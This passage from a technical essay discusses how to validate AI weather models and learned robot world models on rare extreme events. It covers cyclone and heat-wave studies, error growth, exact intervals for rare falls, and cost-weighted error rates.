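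Chalumeau and colleagues tested three probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones and scored location, intensity and calibration separately. In 2025, for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms compared, the AI model FGN gave the storm's actual position a higher probability density than the physics-based ensemble did. It also placed the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately. But both FGN and another AI model, GenCast, underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, and their ensembles had calibration errors.

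FGN and GenCast nearly reproduced the relation between wind and central pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. A single global score would not have shown both the strengths and the weaknesses, particularly because cyclones cover only about 0.5 per cent of the grid points in global climate simulations.

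All 178 cyclones in the study actually occurred, so it could not measure false alarms. The location score also excluded forecasts in which the tracking program found no matching storm. The reference data can also be wrong, since ERA5, the historical dataset used to train the models, underestimates the maximum winds in cyclones. A model can therefore match ERA5 and still underestimate those winds.

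### Forecasting an event and getting its frequency right

A model can forecast extremes well a few days ahead and still get their long-run frequency wrong. A forecast starts from observed weather, which may already contain the beginnings of a storm, but a simulator that runs for months without new observations must produce those beginnings itself, as often as they occur in reality.

This may help explain why the neural emulator in the heat-wave study by Lancelin and colleagues could guide a physics model well but gave the wrong return periods on its own. The emulator got both the average and the variability of summer heat wrong. It still gave the right temperature for a return period of about 2,000 years in France, because the true and simulated curves happened to cross there. The emulator would have passed a test at that level alone, so a builder should compare frequencies at several levels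 of severity.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another way accurate forecasts can differ from real dynamics. Very small differences in the starting weather grow rapidly in physics-based models but much more slowly in typical AI models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the slower growth to training data that omit small or fast processes. In their tests, a version of Pangu-Weather with 24-hour time steps made skilful forecasts for 9.3 days but lacked the rapid growth. A version with one-hour steps had growth closer to that of a physics-based model, but its forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days.

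They did not test how this affects the frequency of extremes. But if a disaster can grow from a tiny disturbance, a model that damps such disturbances could plausibly produce too few disasters. To check a robot's model for this, the builder can start pairs of rollouts from almost identical states near the stairs and compare how quickly the pairs separate in the learned model and in a physics simulator.

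### A validation protocol

The builder should fix the events, thresholds and scores before seeing any results, then hold out whole classes of event from training, as in the test of a hazard detector. A random split may only test whether the model can reproduce a fall from its training data. Holding out every fall on a wet floor tests whether the model can extrapolate from falls on dry floors, much as Sun and colleagues did with strong cyclones. Comparing this model with a second one, trained on some wet-floor falls and tested on others from separate days, shows how much of the error comes from missing examples.

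Next, the builder runs the policy in closed loop in both the model and the reference, from matched starting points, and repeats the reference runs to measure chance variation. For falls, the reference will usually have to be a physics simulator. Replaying the reference actions in the model helps locate an error. If the replay ends correctly but the closed-loop run does not, the generated images probably changed the policy's actions. If the replay also ends wrongly, the model is mispredicting the effects of those actions.

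| Property | What to compare for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Falls per crossing |
| Severity | Distance fallen and force of impact, among falls only |
| Cause | Share of all crossings that end in a fall from slipping, from poor steering or from a collision |
| Boundary | Change in the fall rate between nearby conditions, such as two speeds on a wet floor |

With few events, the builder should use exact intervals, because the usual plus-or-minus formula can be badly wrong. Suppose the robot falls six times in 6,000 independent crossings in the reference and twice in 6,000 in the model. If the two rates were equal, each of these eight falls would be equally likely to come from the reference or the model. The binomial distribution then gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.5 to 30 for the ratio of the reference rate to the model's rate. The model could therefore overstate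 the fall rate by a factor of about two or understate it by a factor of about 30.

More rollouts of the model would not settle this, because six falls in the reference are compatible with any rate from about 0.0004 to 0.0022, which includes the break-even rate of 0.0005. The builder needs a reference large enough to contain about 20 falls to have a good chance of detecting that a model understates falls by a factor of two.

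A builder can use extreme value theory to extrapolate from the largest recorded values of a continuous quantity such as collision force. In the heat-wave study, the intervals from this method contained the correct return periods, but for roughly 1-in-10,000-year events they were up to four times as wide as those from guided sampling. The results also depended strongly on which years were included, so a builder should treat such an extrapolation as a rough check.

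The test set must also include safe crossings that resemble the dangerous ones in lighting, speed and floor condition, so that the builder can measure false alarms as well as misses. The two error rates need weights that reflect how often falls occur and what each error costs. If p is the real fall rate, the expected cost per crossing is

p × miss rate × 2,000 + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × 1.

Suppose one model misses 2 per cent of falls and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of safe crossings, while another misses 10 per cent of falls and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of safe crossings. On a test set with equal numbers of falls and safe crossings, the second model has a slightly lower error rate, 5.5 per cent compared with 6. But if a missed fall counts as a loss of 2,000 and a false alarm as a loss of 1, the first model is better at a real fall rate of 0.001, with an expected loss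 per crossing of 0.14 compared with 0.21. If falls were ten times rarer, the second model would be better, with an expected loss of about 0.03 compared with 0.10.
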